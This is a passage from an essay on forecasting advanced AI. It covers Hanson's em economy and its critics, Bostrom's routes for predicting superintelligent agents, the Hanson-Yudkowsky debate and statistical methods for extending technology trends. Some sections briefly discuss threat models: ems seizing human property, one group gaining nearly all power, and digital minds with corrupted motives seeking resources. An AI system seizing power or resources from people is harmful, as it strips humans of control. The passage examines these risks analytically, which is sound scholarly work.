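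These assumptions favour Hanson's method, because findings about humans are more likely to hold for an em than for any other posthuman. The assumption about other AI now looks doubtful, because AI systems trained on data have advanced rapidly since 2016 and nobody has yet emulated a human brain. If trained systems reach human ability first, his forecast may never apply, though parts of its reasoning could still be useful.

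### From copying to wages to daily life

Raising and educating a human worker takes about twenty years, and the next worker needs the same twenty years. An em needs training only once, after which its owner can copy it. Hanson explained to Gizmodo what this would do to pay. In symbols, the wage for a type of job must fall to about

w = h + t/n + p,

where h is the hourly cost of renting and running the hardware, t is the cost of training for each hour of one em's working life, n is the number of trained copies, and p is whatever extra payoff it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job. Suppose, to invent some figures, that hardware costs $1 an hour and training $2. Leaving p aside, a single em would have to earn $3 an hour. With a thousand copies, training adds only a fifth of a cent to each copy's hourly cost, and the wage can fall to just over $1.

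Wages fall because, as long as a job pays more than the cost of a copy's hardware and utilities, someone can profit by making another copy to do it. Malthus argued similarly in 1798 that human wages fall to subsistence when population can grow faster than output. The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's at George Mason University, wrote on Econlib that this model has been "a colossal failure for centuries" for biological humans but suits minds that people can copy like software. Hanson expects almost all wages to settle within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once ems made from a thousand different people compete for jobs and a thousand useful tweaks are available.

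One of Caplan's readers, Bill Woolsey, asked why anyone would want so many ems. Malthus could point to sexual desire, but ems don't reproduce as a side effect of something they enjoy. Hanson's argument relies instead on the profit from one more worker, which motivates investors whether or not the workers are human. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* describes a similar argument about AI systems with no human template. If their numbers grow much faster than the supply of factories and other equipment, each additional worker adds less to output, and wages fall. That argument fails if people can expand the equipment as quickly as the hardware that runs the AI. Hanson accepts that governments could also force wages up with minimum wage laws or prevent the fall with strong global limits on copying, though he thinks such limits would require a great deal of surveillance.

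Hanson then reasons that because ems earn little more than their running costs, they would work most of the time, perhaps twelve hours of each day as they experience it. Most of the work is done by "spurs", copies that are made for a single task, often an hour long, and then ended or retired. Ems need not go hungry or live in squalor, though, because they spend their leisure in very comfortable and beautiful virtual surroundings. Employers can copy the best workers, so most wages go to copies of the thousand most productive people. He expects these ems to be more often married, religious and conscientious than people today, because people with those traits are more productive.

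The chain of reasoning begins with supply and demand and ends with statistics about human personality. The early steps would hold for almost any worker that can be copied cheaply, but the later ones hold only if ems stay much like the people they were made from.

### What the critics attacked

In a list of ten objections on Econlib (2016), Caplan argued that employers would choose humble workaholics with little personal life, who would serve without complaint. Most of the human detail in the book would then be roughly the opposite of the truth.

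In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander wrote that he liked the book but expected employers to go further and alter the ems themselves. He thought drugs and surgery on the emulated brain would remove sexual desire and stray thoughts until ems were "effectively inhuman". Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em* that human habits evolved because they helped our ancestors compete, so repairing and repurposing them makes more sense than throwing them out. For example, breaks seem to raise output regardless of a worker's motivation, a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and love can help people form useful relationships.

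This reply is reasonable while nobody can safely edit a brain, but it is unclear how long that will last. A commenter on Hanson's reply pointed out that an em which did the same work with 10 per cent less processing power could take over an industry, so researchers would have a strong incentive to produce one. Bayesian Investor's *The Age of Em* (2016) also identifies as one of the most uncertain assumptions that human-level minds will stay hard to understand. Competition drives em wages down in Hanson's account, but it would also reward people for removing the human traits on which he bases the rest of it.

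Caplan also asked why employers would not threaten ems with pain. Hanson had argued that modern employers hardly ever use pain, which suggests that it does not motivate skilled workers. Caplan answered that employers avoid it because their workers would quit, and that Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not quit, feared execution and built a bomb. In a later exchange on Econlib (2016), Hanson said that threats work only for the most routine and physical labour, and that the few hundred most productive people alive are a better guide to ems. Caplan replied that those people are free to leave. His point seems right, since we can learn little from free workers about workers whose owners can switch them off. Hanson also argues that low em wages leave slave owners little to gain, but this only explains why people might not bother to own ems, and leaves open how an owner would treat them.

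Hanson and Caplan also disagreed about the safety of ordinary humans, who would begin the era owning everything. Hanson thought it "a reasonable hope" that ems would leave humans in peace as a kind of retired class, because both groups would depend on the same legal and financial systems. Caplan argued that because ems would live through millennia in one human year, even a 0.5 per cent chance per generation of ems seizing human property would add up to about 40 per cent over the year. That figure is correct for about a hundred generations (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39) if the risk stays the same however long the peace has lasted. Hanson did not dispute it. He said that he offered no guarantees and could say little about what would follow the em era, which he expected to last a year or two.

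Caplan, also on Econlib (2016), placed the book overall at about the 20th percentile for accuracy by academic standards and at the 99th or higher for its number of forecasts. This is only his judgement, as no ems exist to check it against.

### Bostrom's tracks and three routes

Hanson expects competition to shape the future whether or not anyone likes the result. Bostrom suggested in 1998 that the values of a superintelligence's creators would determine which of a few end states the world reaches, which leads to a different kind of forecast. He called this the track hypothesis because he expected that once events were on a track towards one of these states, they would follow it inevitably. A superintelligence might in theory have the goal of turning the universe into park benches, but Bostrom found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one with that goal.

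The hypothesis predicts an eventual outcome without predicting the path to it. This can be reasonable because the outcome is sometimes easier to predict than the steps along the way. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, gives the example of a traveller whose position after one hour is very uncertain, although she will predictably have arrived after five. But she will arrive where she planned only if nobody else controls her route. If many superintelligences with different values compete, those that spend resources on what they value may lose to those that spend everything on growth. The outcome would then look more like Hanson's world than like any of the tracks.

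Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes three ways people might predict a superintelligent agent's behaviour. The first is from its design. If programmers can reliably give an agent a goal, we can predict that it will pursue that goal, and we may be able to guess the goal beforehand from what we know about the programmers. This approach keeps the central idea of the track hypothesis but explicitly depends on the programmers' skill.

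The second route is inheritance, in which a digital mind made from a human template may keep that person's motives, as Hanson assumes ems will. Bostrom warned that the copying process or later enhancements could corrupt those motives. AI systems that learn from human writing don't fit this route neatly, because they pick up many human patterns of speech and reasoning without being copies of anyone.

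Finally, forecasters can rely on instrumental convergence. This theory requires the least information about who built an agent or how, but it predicts only the agent's intermediate goals.

Forecasters can combine predictions based on design, inheritance and common instrumental goals, which fail under different conditions. Predictions based on inheritance would fail for an upload whose motives had been secretly damaged, but it might still seek resources. A well-designed agent with a modest goal might seek hardly any, in which case its design would be a better basis for prediction.

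### Four comparisons with the past

Forecasters can seldom use theories like these to predict how fast a change will come or who will benefit. They usually base those predictions on a reference class, a set of past cases they consider comparable, so the predictions depend heavily on which cases they choose.

The rise of humans over other animals is one comparison that might still hold. Humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor several million years ago, and human decisions now largely determine where chimpanzees can live. The Neanderthals and every other human species have disappeared. If this comparison holds, a new kind of mind would end up with nearly all the power. How fast that would happen is less clear, because early humans spread quickly by the standards of evolution but took hundreds of thousands of years to double their numbers.

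Hanson's own reference class is a sequence of growth modes, long periods during which the world economy grew at a roughly constant rate. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, combined estimates of world output over two million years and added the earlier growth of animal brains for reference. His preferred model gives these figures:

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode |
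|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140 times |

If the next mode is faster than industry by one of these three factors, the world economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson calls this a "remarkably precise estimate", but much of the precision comes from the choice of model. Another model in the same paper fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent instead of 1.7, and gives a next doubling time of between 0.05 and 4 years. His estimates have also changed over time. In a June 1998 email headed *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he gave a range of one month to four years, while the abstract of the December 2000 version of his paper mentions a doubling time "measured in days".

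In the preferred model, growth at the date when industry begins to dominate is the average of the farming and industrial rates, or about 5.5 per cent a year, whereas the world economy has grown by little more than 3 per cent in most recent years. Hanson warned that his timing estimates were less reliable than his growth rates. If each mode brings about as many doublings of output as an earlier one did, the hunting and farming modes imply that the next should have arrived in 1976 or 1996, and the growth of animal brains implies that it should arrive in 2072.

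The historical growth data are also weak. One contributor to *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had built an elaborate growth model himself, doubted that "fancy math" gives more insight than verbal debate when the data are so bad. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* leaves open how much weight such trends deserve.

According to Hanson, past transitions differed in how much they concentrated power. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other on Earth, but farming and industry spread their benefits much more widely. He credits this mainly to information, which leaks more easily between competitors than it once did, and he expects the next transition to follow the recent pattern. However, very fast growth would make even a small lead valuable. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow about 8,000-fold in six months, so a country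 that started six months late might be far behind before it could use the leaked information.

In their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use a third reference class, comparing AI with general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, that eventually affect most of the economy. When electric motors became available, factory owners at first put one where the steam engine had been and gained little. The large gains came decades later, after engineers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor around the flow of work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades too, because organisations, laws and working habits change slowly even when inventions arrive quickly. They expect people and institutions to remain in control, and they worry that policies meant to keep powerful AI in a few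 hands would concentrate power.

Max More also predicted gradual change in his surge scenario. He thought that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take years, decades or even centuries, and that slower people and organisations would then hold the new machines back. As evidence that they would, he pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before anyone could see much improvement in productivity. He thought superintelligence would most likely come from closer integration of humans and machines, in which case it could spread quickly to many people and no single machine would rule. He still expected progress to speed up more than people are used to, so his forecast falls between Hanson's and that of Narayanan and Kapoor.

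A forecaster can get a doubling time of two weeks or a transition lasting decades, depending on the precedent they choose. Counting similarities won't settle which precedent to use, because AI resembles electricity in having uses almost everywhere and early humans in being able to solve unfamiliar problems.

### The 2008 debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this choice for weeks in late 2008, in blog posts later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 per cent. He understood Yudkowsky to put it at more than 10 per cent.

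Hanson opened with the precedent of Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who proposed in 1962 using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 he could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson thought that if self-improving tools could ever let a small group overtake everyone else, Engelbart's team had as good a chance as any. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community. Yudkowsky was flabbergasted that anyone would compare Engelbart's mouse with a self-improving AI, because Engelbart's tools had helped human engineers without redesigning their brains.

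Yudkowsky objected that a pattern may stop when its causes change. Human engineers produced Moore's law, so its past regularity is poor evidence about a time when much faster minds design the chips. He would have accepted extending the curve from 2008 to 2015, since the same sort of engineers would still be at work. For a wholly new situation, he recommended the "weak inside view", in which the forecaster considers the causes at work and draws only loose conclusions, and only where the arguments strongly favour one side. For example, if engineers thought a million times faster, technology should progress faster, but he would not say by how much.

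Hanson replied that everyone makes sense of new things with abstractions learned from old ones. An abstraction leaves out some details to emphasise others. To find out how hard a hammer strikes, we need its length and the mass of its head and can ignore its colour, although colour matters if we want to hang it on a wall. Thousands of researchers had spent decades testing the abstractions of growth economics on different cases, but Yudkowsky had worked out many of his own, and few others had used them.

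Yudkowsky answered that it matters where an abstraction comes from. We can predict from other people's deaths that drinking hemlock will kill Socrates. We can also predict it from the way the poison acts on nerves and muscles, even if we have never seen a case. We could use the second method to predict whether hemlock would harm an animal that nobody had ever poisoned. Yudkowsky thought that anyone who grouped human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI under the word "singularity" had nearly assumed the conclusion.

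Yudkowsky's point about causes is sound, but picturing causes doesn't guarantee the right answer either. His example of fast engineers is less obvious once one considers what else limits progress. Hanson had argued in 1998 that faster thinking makes some kinds of production cheaper, which raises output once but need not make it grow faster afterwards. Yudkowsky was discussing technology and Hanson the whole economy, so they could both be right. But their disagreement shows that an argument can look lopsided to someone who has left out a cause. In 2008 Hanson listed two feasible approaches to machine intelligence, hand-coding and brain emulation, and took Yudkowsky to agree. Developers have since built the most capable systems a third way, by training large networks on data.

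Hanson estimated a probability of between a quarter and a half that his series of growth modes would not continue roughly as before, although critics sometimes accuse him of proposing a law of history. He was much more confident that the concepts of growth economics would apply to AI than that the next doubling time would fit the pattern. The two claims deserve different treatment because concepts such as labour, capital and cost apply to any economy that combines scarce inputs, whoever does the work. The speed-up of about 150 times comes from three past transitions, and nothing in the concepts implies it.

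### Naming the mechanism

A practical test can draw on both sides of the debate. Before relying on a theory or a precedent, the forecaster should name the mechanism that produced the past pattern and say whether it would still operate after the change in question.

The test gives a mixed result for Hanson's assumption that the em economy would double every month. The growth modes form a pattern, but their causes probably differed. Farming populations grew by clearing land and improving crops, for example, while industry depended on fossil fuels and scientific research. The pattern alone therefore gives little reason to expect another jump of the same size. Hanson's second argument has a clearer mechanism. Today factories can make machines quickly but not the workers to operate them. If they could also make workers, the economy could grow as fast as its equipment could reproduce. Hanson cited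 a 3D printer that could print about half of its own parts in three days. The printer could copy itself in about a week if the other parts took equally long, or in about five weeks if they took ten times as long.

This mechanism would also apply to AI systems other than ems, but the example omits the main difficulty. Such printers make their own plastic pieces but depend on other factories for motors and electronics, which in turn depend on mines, chip plants and power stations. The economy can grow only as fast as its slowest-growing essential input. Caplan made a similar objection when he listed zoning, natural resources and location among hundreds of possible bottlenecks. Hanson replied that people could have used the same argument to rule out farming or industry. Caplan answered that doubling output every month means overcoming bottlenecks one after another at an accelerating rate. He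 put the probability of monthly doubling, given ems, at one in a million at most, and said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the present growth rate. A probability that low would need its own justification, but he mainly cited the general unreliability of fantastic claims. The printer example makes faster growth plausible, but we can't use it to estimate how much faster growth would be.

| Forecast | Mechanism behind it | Would it survive? |
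|---|---|---|
| Copyable workers earn little more than their running costs | Someone profits by adding copies until pay falls | Yes, for any copyable worker, if the law allows copying and hardware is easy to expand |
| Ems take breaks, daydream and fall in love | Human brains work well with these habits | Only until someone can profitably edit the brains |
| AI takes decades to transform the economy | Human organisations learn and reorganise slowly | Where people still run the organisations; less so where AI systems run them |
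| A superintelligence has to keep pace with slower partners | It needs their money, permission and equipment | Until it can obtain these from other AI systems |
| One group ends up with nearly all the power | Rivals can't copy its advantage in time | Depends on how fast the leader grows and how well it keeps secrets |

The test can mislead, because people can invent a mechanism for almost any pattern once they have seen it. A mechanism is more credible if it has also worked where other conditions differed. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer suggested that technology advances faster in larger populations because more people have more ideas. He checked this against regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500 the largest, Eurasia and Africa together, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania.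 Five or so regions are a small sample, and they differed in climate and wildlife as well as population. Still, because the mechanism depends on the number of minds looking for ideas, it should carry over to AI systems that can do original research, since copying them would add to that number, but not to systems that only apply what people have already discovered.

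## Extending a measured trend and computing its error

A forecaster who expects the mechanism behind a trend to keep operating can extend the trend and calculate the forecast's likely error. The forecaster chooses a quantity, fits a model to its past values, and tests the model by hindcasting, which means forecasting years whose results are already known. The forecaster then uses the errors in those tests to estimate the error of the real forecast. Researchers have tried this on dozens of ordinary technologies, from beer to computer memory, and it worked fairly well.

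### Fitting a trend

The chosen quantity has to mean the same thing throughout the trend. A kilowatt-hour of electricity was the same in 1960 as it is now, so we can compare its price across the decades. The price of a television set is harder to interpret because the sets have improved so much.

In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Farmer and Lafond looked for one simple model that would suit any technology that gets cheaper. They worked with the logarithm of cost because costs tend to change by percentages. On a log scale, a fall from $100 to $90 is the same size as a fall from $10 to $9.

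Forecasters had usually drawn the best straight line through the logged costs. Anyone who does this assumes that an unusually expensive year leaves no trace and that costs will return to the line. Farmer and Lafond instead treated log cost as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t).

Here y(t) is the log of the cost in year t, and μ, the drift, is the average yearly change. n(t) is a random shock with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of K, the volatility. If K is 0.1, a typical year's change differs from the average by about 10 percentage points. Shocks last in this model because each year's cost starts from where the previous year's ended. Farmer and Lafond found that the model forecast better on average than the straight line, especially over short periods.

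To estimate the drift, the forecaster averages the last m yearly changes. The years in between cancel out, so only the first and last costs affect the result:

estimated μ = (y(t) − y(t − m)) / m.

The forecast for τ years ahead is then the latest log cost plus τ times the estimated drift.

### Why the error grows

Such a forecast has two sources of error. One is the new shocks that will arrive every year. Because these shocks are independent, their variances add, so after τ years they contribute τK² to the variance of the error.

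The estimated drift will also be slightly wrong. An average of m independent changes has a variance of K²/m. The forecaster multiplies the drift by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ², so this mistake contributes τ²K²/m. Together the two give

variance of the error = K² (τ + τ²/m).

The two terms are equal when τ = m, that is, when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the records go back. In longer forecasts, not knowing the true trend causes more error than future surprises do.

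This formula is exact if the forecaster knows K. In practice K has to come from the same m changes, and a short record may happen to look calmer than the technology really is. The forecaster would then state too small an error. Farmer and Lafond show that, relative to the square of the estimated K, the expected squared error is larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3):

expected squared error ≈ K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m), with K estimated from the data.

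The extra factor is 2 for a record of five yearly changes and about 1.17 for fifteen.

Suppose a product costs $100 today, its log cost has fallen by an average of 0.1 a year over the last fifteen years, and its volatility is also 0.1. The forecast for ten years ahead is $37. The expected squared error is

0.01 × 14/12 × (10 + 100/15) ≈ 0.194.

Its square root is 0.44, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.55, so the real cost should lie between $24 and $57 about two times in three. At thirty years the factor is 2.8, and the $5 forecast has a range of $1.80 to $14. If the forecaster knew K exactly, the factors would be 1.5 and 2.6.

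### What the hindcasts found

Farmer and Lafond gathered cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had clearly become cheaper. For every possible starting year in each record, they estimated the drift and volatility from the previous five yearly changes, then forecast the cost in each later year on record, up to twenty years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts.

The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice the predicted value. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to autocorrelation, the tendency of unusually good years to follow one another. They accounted for it by adding a fraction θ of the previous year's shock to each year's change. With θ = 0.63, the predicted errors matched the real ones at nearly every horizon. In the example above, this correction raises the factor from 1.55 to about 1.8 at ten years and from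 2.8 to about 4 at thirty.

They chose 0.63 because it gave the best match, so the match is weaker evidence than a fresh test would be. When they estimated θ from the technologies' own records, the average was only about 0.25, which is too low to explain the errors. Still, a single value fitted all twenty horizons at once, which was not guaranteed. They think θ probably does really differ between technologies, but most records are too short to measure it separately for each.

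Longer records gave better forecasts, at least up to sixteen yearly changes. Forecasts more than about eleven years ahead seemed optimistic, as costs tended to fall slightly less than predicted. Evidence also quickly becomes scarce at longer horizons. Farmer and Lafond found that including forecasts of up to 73 years did not change their results much, but all the forecasts beyond 34 years are for American milk.

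Technologies that improve faster also tend to be more volatile, as these examples from their data show:

| Technology | Years of data | Average yearly change in cost | Volatility K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | −57% | 0.83 |
| Transistors | 38 | −39% | 0.24 |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 37 | −36% | 0.38 |
| Solar panels | 34 | −10% | 0.15 |
| Black-and-white televisions | 22 | −7% | 0.08 |
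| Geothermal electricity | 26 | −5% | 0.02 |

The trends that people most often cite in forecasts of superintelligence are near the top of this table, where a forecast needs the widest error margins.

Farmer and Lafond published a full range of probabilities for the future price of solar panels. They expected the price to keep falling by about 10 per cent a year, with a 5 per cent chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. This is more useful than a single predicted price because it also covers the risk that the trend will fail. Modis complained in *The Singularity Myth* that Kurzweil neglects to estimate such uncertainties in his work on the singularity.

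### Time or experience

Costs may fall because people learn from making things, in which case it makes more sense to plot them against the total number made than against time. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright noticed that aeroplanes became cheaper by a constant percentage each time the total number ever built doubled. Economists call this an experience curve.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, compared experience curves with a generalised Moore's law, in which costs fall at a steady rate over time. They used 51 of the 53 technologies and gave the experience curves an advantage by using actual production figures for the forecast years. Even so, the experience curves did only slightly better, and the two methods' errors were usually similar in direction and size.

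Cumulative production tends to grow exponentially, so a steady change in log cost with log cumulative production is also a steady change over time. If cumulative production grows at a rate r per year, and log cost changes by ω for each unit increase in log cumulative production, then log cost changes by ωr per year. For solar panels, r was 0.318 and ω was −0.380, which gives −0.121 per year. Lafond and colleagues also measured the drift directly and found −0.121.

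Even when yearly production fluctuates, the running total grows smoothly. By one calculation, if production grows by about 10 per cent a year, the variance in the growth of the total is only about a twentieth of the variance in the growth of production. So we can seldom tell from past data whether costs fall with time or with total production.

Whether costs fall with production or only with time matters when someone intends to change how much people produce. If production lowers costs, a government could bring them down sooner with subsidies or hold them up with a ban, but neither policy would have any effect if costs depend only on time. Lafond and colleagues stress that nobody has established whether production lowers costs or lower costs raise production, since low prices also lead people to buy more. A forecaster who extends the trend in computing prices through a period of export controls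 or a construction boom is therefore relying on an untested assumption about what causes prices to fall.

### Trends chosen because they are rising

All these calculations assume that the quantity being extrapolated was the right one to choose. Chislenko complained in 1998 that people always plot whatever is about to peak. He recalled working out with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. A baby about 50 centimetres long is usually a little over a metre tall at five. Two more doublings would make the child over four metres tall at fifteen.

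We can recognize the mistake because we know how other children grow. The boy's own measurements could not have revealed it, since his height really had doubled. Farmer and Lafond's method is strong for the same reason, because it uses many technologies to estimate how reliable the trend in any one of them is likely to be.

Choosing the fastest trend causes a further error that the formula leaves out. For example, twenty technologies might all have costs that really fall by 0.05 a year on the log scale, each with a volatility of 0.1. A forecaster with five yearly changes for each will estimate their drifts with a standard error of 0.1/√5, or about 0.045. By luck alone, the fastest-falling cost will appear to fall by about 0.13 a year. Extending that trend for ten years gives a predicted cost less than half of what the true drift implies. The forecaster can avoid this by choosing the quantity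 before looking at its growth, or by reporting how many others were considered.

### S-curves that look exponential

Kurzweil sees an exponential trend in technology as a whole, which he calls the law of accelerating returns. On his blog The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly credits him with showing that the pattern extends well beyond computer chips. Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts for businesses, thinks such trends are the early parts of S-curves and that many are about to slow.

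Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, begins with a law that biologists use for rabbits in a fenced field. Growth is proportional both to the growth so far and to the growth still to come, so it is slow at first, fastest in the middle and slow again near the end. The result is the logistic curve,

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀))),

where M is the ceiling, t₀ is the date when X reaches half of it, and α sets the steepness. Long before t₀ the curve is almost identical to the exponential M·e^(α(t − t₀)). A little algebra shows how it departs from it:

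X(t) = M·e^(α(t − t₀)) × (1 − X(t)/M).

A quantity at 1 per cent of its ceiling is therefore 1 per cent below the exponential, and one at 13 per cent is 13 per cent below. Modis thinks most people could tell the curves apart by the second point, when the quantity can still grow about sevenfold.

In real data the bend would be harder to see. With a volatility of 0.1, random shocks alone typically shift a quantity by more than 30 per cent over ten years, which would easily hide a shortfall of 13 per cent. If the bend is not yet visible, the forecaster learns only that the ceiling is probably some way off, and it could be ten times the present level or ten million times.

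Modis tries to close this gap with a second claim, that a growth process below 10 per cent of its ceiling cannot have a serious impact on society, but Moore's law is a counterexample. If the claim were true, a trend that already matters could grow at most tenfold. Intel's Pentium processor had 3.1 million transistors in 1993, when computers had already changed most offices and banks. In 2021 Apple sold a laptop whose processor had 57 billion, more than 18,000 times as many.

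In 2012 Modis also predicted that transistor numbers would grow less than eightfold before levelling off. Intel's largest processor that year had 3.1 billion transistors, so Apple's chip exceeded his limit, and the number had kept doubling about every two years. He expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to rise from 18 per cent of the population and level off at 33 per cent in ten years, though he thought it would grow again later. By 2022 about two thirds of the world's people were online.

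One of Modis's best examples also later failed. The total amount of oil ever produced in the United States had closely followed an S-curve, which implies that yearly output should rise to a single peak and then decline. Output did peak in 1970. But Modis, like Malthus, could not allow for future discoveries. Drillers later learned to extract oil from shale, and output passed the old peak in 2018.

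According to Modis, Kurzweil accepts that all exponential growth eventually slows, but expects the important trends to do so only after the singularity. Kurzweil argues that when one technology reaches its limit, another takes over, so a series of small S-curves can add up to a long exponential. Modis (2011), in *there will be no singularity extended*, replies that growth is slow in the gaps between one S-curve and the next. He adds in the 2012 chapter that the whole series follows a larger S-curve. That may be true, but forecasters would still have to find the larger curve's ceiling.

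His evidence of a slowdown includes the American economy, whose growth a logistic curve fits about three times better than an exponential. The best logistic can never fit worse, because an exponential is a logistic curve with an infinitely high ceiling. An improvement that large would still normally be persuasive, but if shocks to the economy have lasting effects, as they do in a random walk, a run of bad years can make growth look logistic even when no ceiling is near.

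Modis has applied the same method to history as a whole by dating "milestones" such as the control of fire and fitting a curve to them. *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* reports that an exponential curve predicted new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, none of which appeared, whereas a logistic curve put the next one at about 2033. Modis (2024) repeated that date and predicted another milestone around 2078. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) counts AI as a milestone and now puts the next one of comparable importance around 2050 to 2052. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) still expects novelty to begin slowing soon.

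These forecasts are hard to score because someone has to decide what counts as a milestone. If AI counts as one, it arrived earlier than the logistic curve predicted a milestone would. Anyone who plots milestones to defend the exponential curve has the same difficulty.

Trends can also bend upwards. *review of kurzweil the singularity is near*, a discussion on the website LessWrong, notes that the rate of improvement in DNA sequencing suddenly increased several times over. A forecaster who knows only that the present rate will change can't tell whether it will rise or fall.

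### Trends that run into limits

A physical limit can show that a trend must end even if nothing in the data suggests it. People now use energy at a rate of about 2 × 10¹³ watts. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, which is 1.9 × 10¹³ times as much, or about 13.3 factors of ten. If energy use grew tenfold every century, or by about 2.3 per cent a year, it would pass the Sun's entire output in about 1,330 years.

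It would pass all the sunlight that reaches the Earth much sooner, in about 390 years. In less than 2,400 years it would pass the output of every star in our galaxy, about 10³⁷ watts. By then nobody could have travelled more than 2,400 light-years from Earth, while the galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across.

The error formula does not account for this. It treats the extended trend as the middle of the range, so it gives a one-half chance that people will be using more than the Sun's output in 1,330 years. An article from the Institute for Advanced Study makes the general point that nobody can extrapolate an exponential beyond its range of validity. The data do not show that range, so the forecaster has to find it by comparing the forecast with physical limits.

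Many trends end long before they reach such a limit. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at an airspeed of about 50 kilometres an hour in 1903, and the crew of Apollo 10 reached 39,900 kilometres an hour on their return from the Moon in 1969. At the same rate of growth, astronauts would have reached about 6.3 million kilometres an hour by 2019. That is less than 1 per cent of the speed of light, the physical limit, but by then no crew had gone faster than Apollo 10. Once astronauts could reach the Moon, nobody would pay for a much faster trip.

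### The failures nobody recorded

Hindcasting measures how reliable a method was for the technologies in the data, and those are rarely a fair sample. Lafond and colleagues warn that their own sample is probably strongly biased. They took most of their records from published studies of experience curves, and researchers have little reason to publish a curve for a technology that never became cheaper. Many of the records are for chemicals and come from one book that a consulting firm published in 1972.

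Farmer and Lafond narrowed the sample further by dropping 13 of their 66 technologies because they showed no clear improvement. They judged this from each technology's whole record, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. One of the 13 was nuclear electricity. Its cost rose over the years they studied, while for decades experts predicted costs about three times too low.

The error formula gives the expected size of a forecast's error if the technology keeps improving. About 20 per cent of the technologies (13 of 66) did not, and the real proportion is probably higher because many failed technologies left no cost record. This risk is smaller for a technology that has improved for a long time, but the formula still omits it.

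### From a faster computer to a mind

Even with a perfect forecast of the price of computing, predicting intelligence requires a premise that connects the two. Moravec supplied one in 1998. He estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions a second to do the work of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye that begins to process images. The brain is about 100,000 times larger, so he concluded that 10¹⁴ instructions a second would match it. He expected affordable machines to reach that speed in the 2020s.

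In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil put the requirement at 10¹⁶ calculations a second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by about 2020. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his further predictions that by 2029 an AI will do everything any human can do, and that by 2045 people will multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines.

Moravec's hardware forecast was good. In 2022 Nvidia began selling a $1,600 graphics card that performs more than 10¹⁴ simple operations a second, although these are not quite the instructions he was counting. But the card alone does not have a mind. AI systems that can hold a conversation or write software run on similar chips, but only after developers have trained them. Moravec and Kurzweil knew that software was necessary and expected it to arrive at about the same time as the hardware, but their charts of computing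 power could not show whether it would.

Most of the uncertainty also lies in the second premise. Suppose the cost of computing falls as the cost of transistors did in Farmer and Lafond's data, by 0.50 a year on the log scale with a volatility of 0.24. With their 37 yearly changes and the correction for autocorrelation, the standard error of a forecast twenty years ahead is a factor of about 6, which is less than four years of progress at this rate.

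Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of 100, which is about nine years of growth at the trend rate. The estimates at the 1992 workshop that Vinge described differed by a factor of ten million, which is about 32 years of growth. Nobody could test these estimates against past data, as Farmer and Lafond did with cost forecasts, because no machine had yet matched a brain.

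Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* describes the singularity as fundamentally a claim about how fast machine intelligence will grow. A chart of chip prices doesn't measure that growth. Chislenko remarked in 1998 that if programmers could model a small insect's intelligence, and computers then became a million times faster, the result would be "a lot of very fast insects".

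Forecasters can measure something closer to the abilities they want to predict by tracking AI systems' performance, such as their benchmark scores or the length of the tasks they complete. They still have to assume a link between this performance and those abilities, but they can test at least part of that assumption on existing systems.

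## A worked case: from the length of AI tasks to superhuman AI

The best-known measure of what AI systems can do is the length of the tasks they complete. It comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called this measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. METR publishes its results and has publicly corrected a mistake, so an outsider can follow the forecast from the first measurement to the claims about superhuman machines.

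### How METR measures a time horizon

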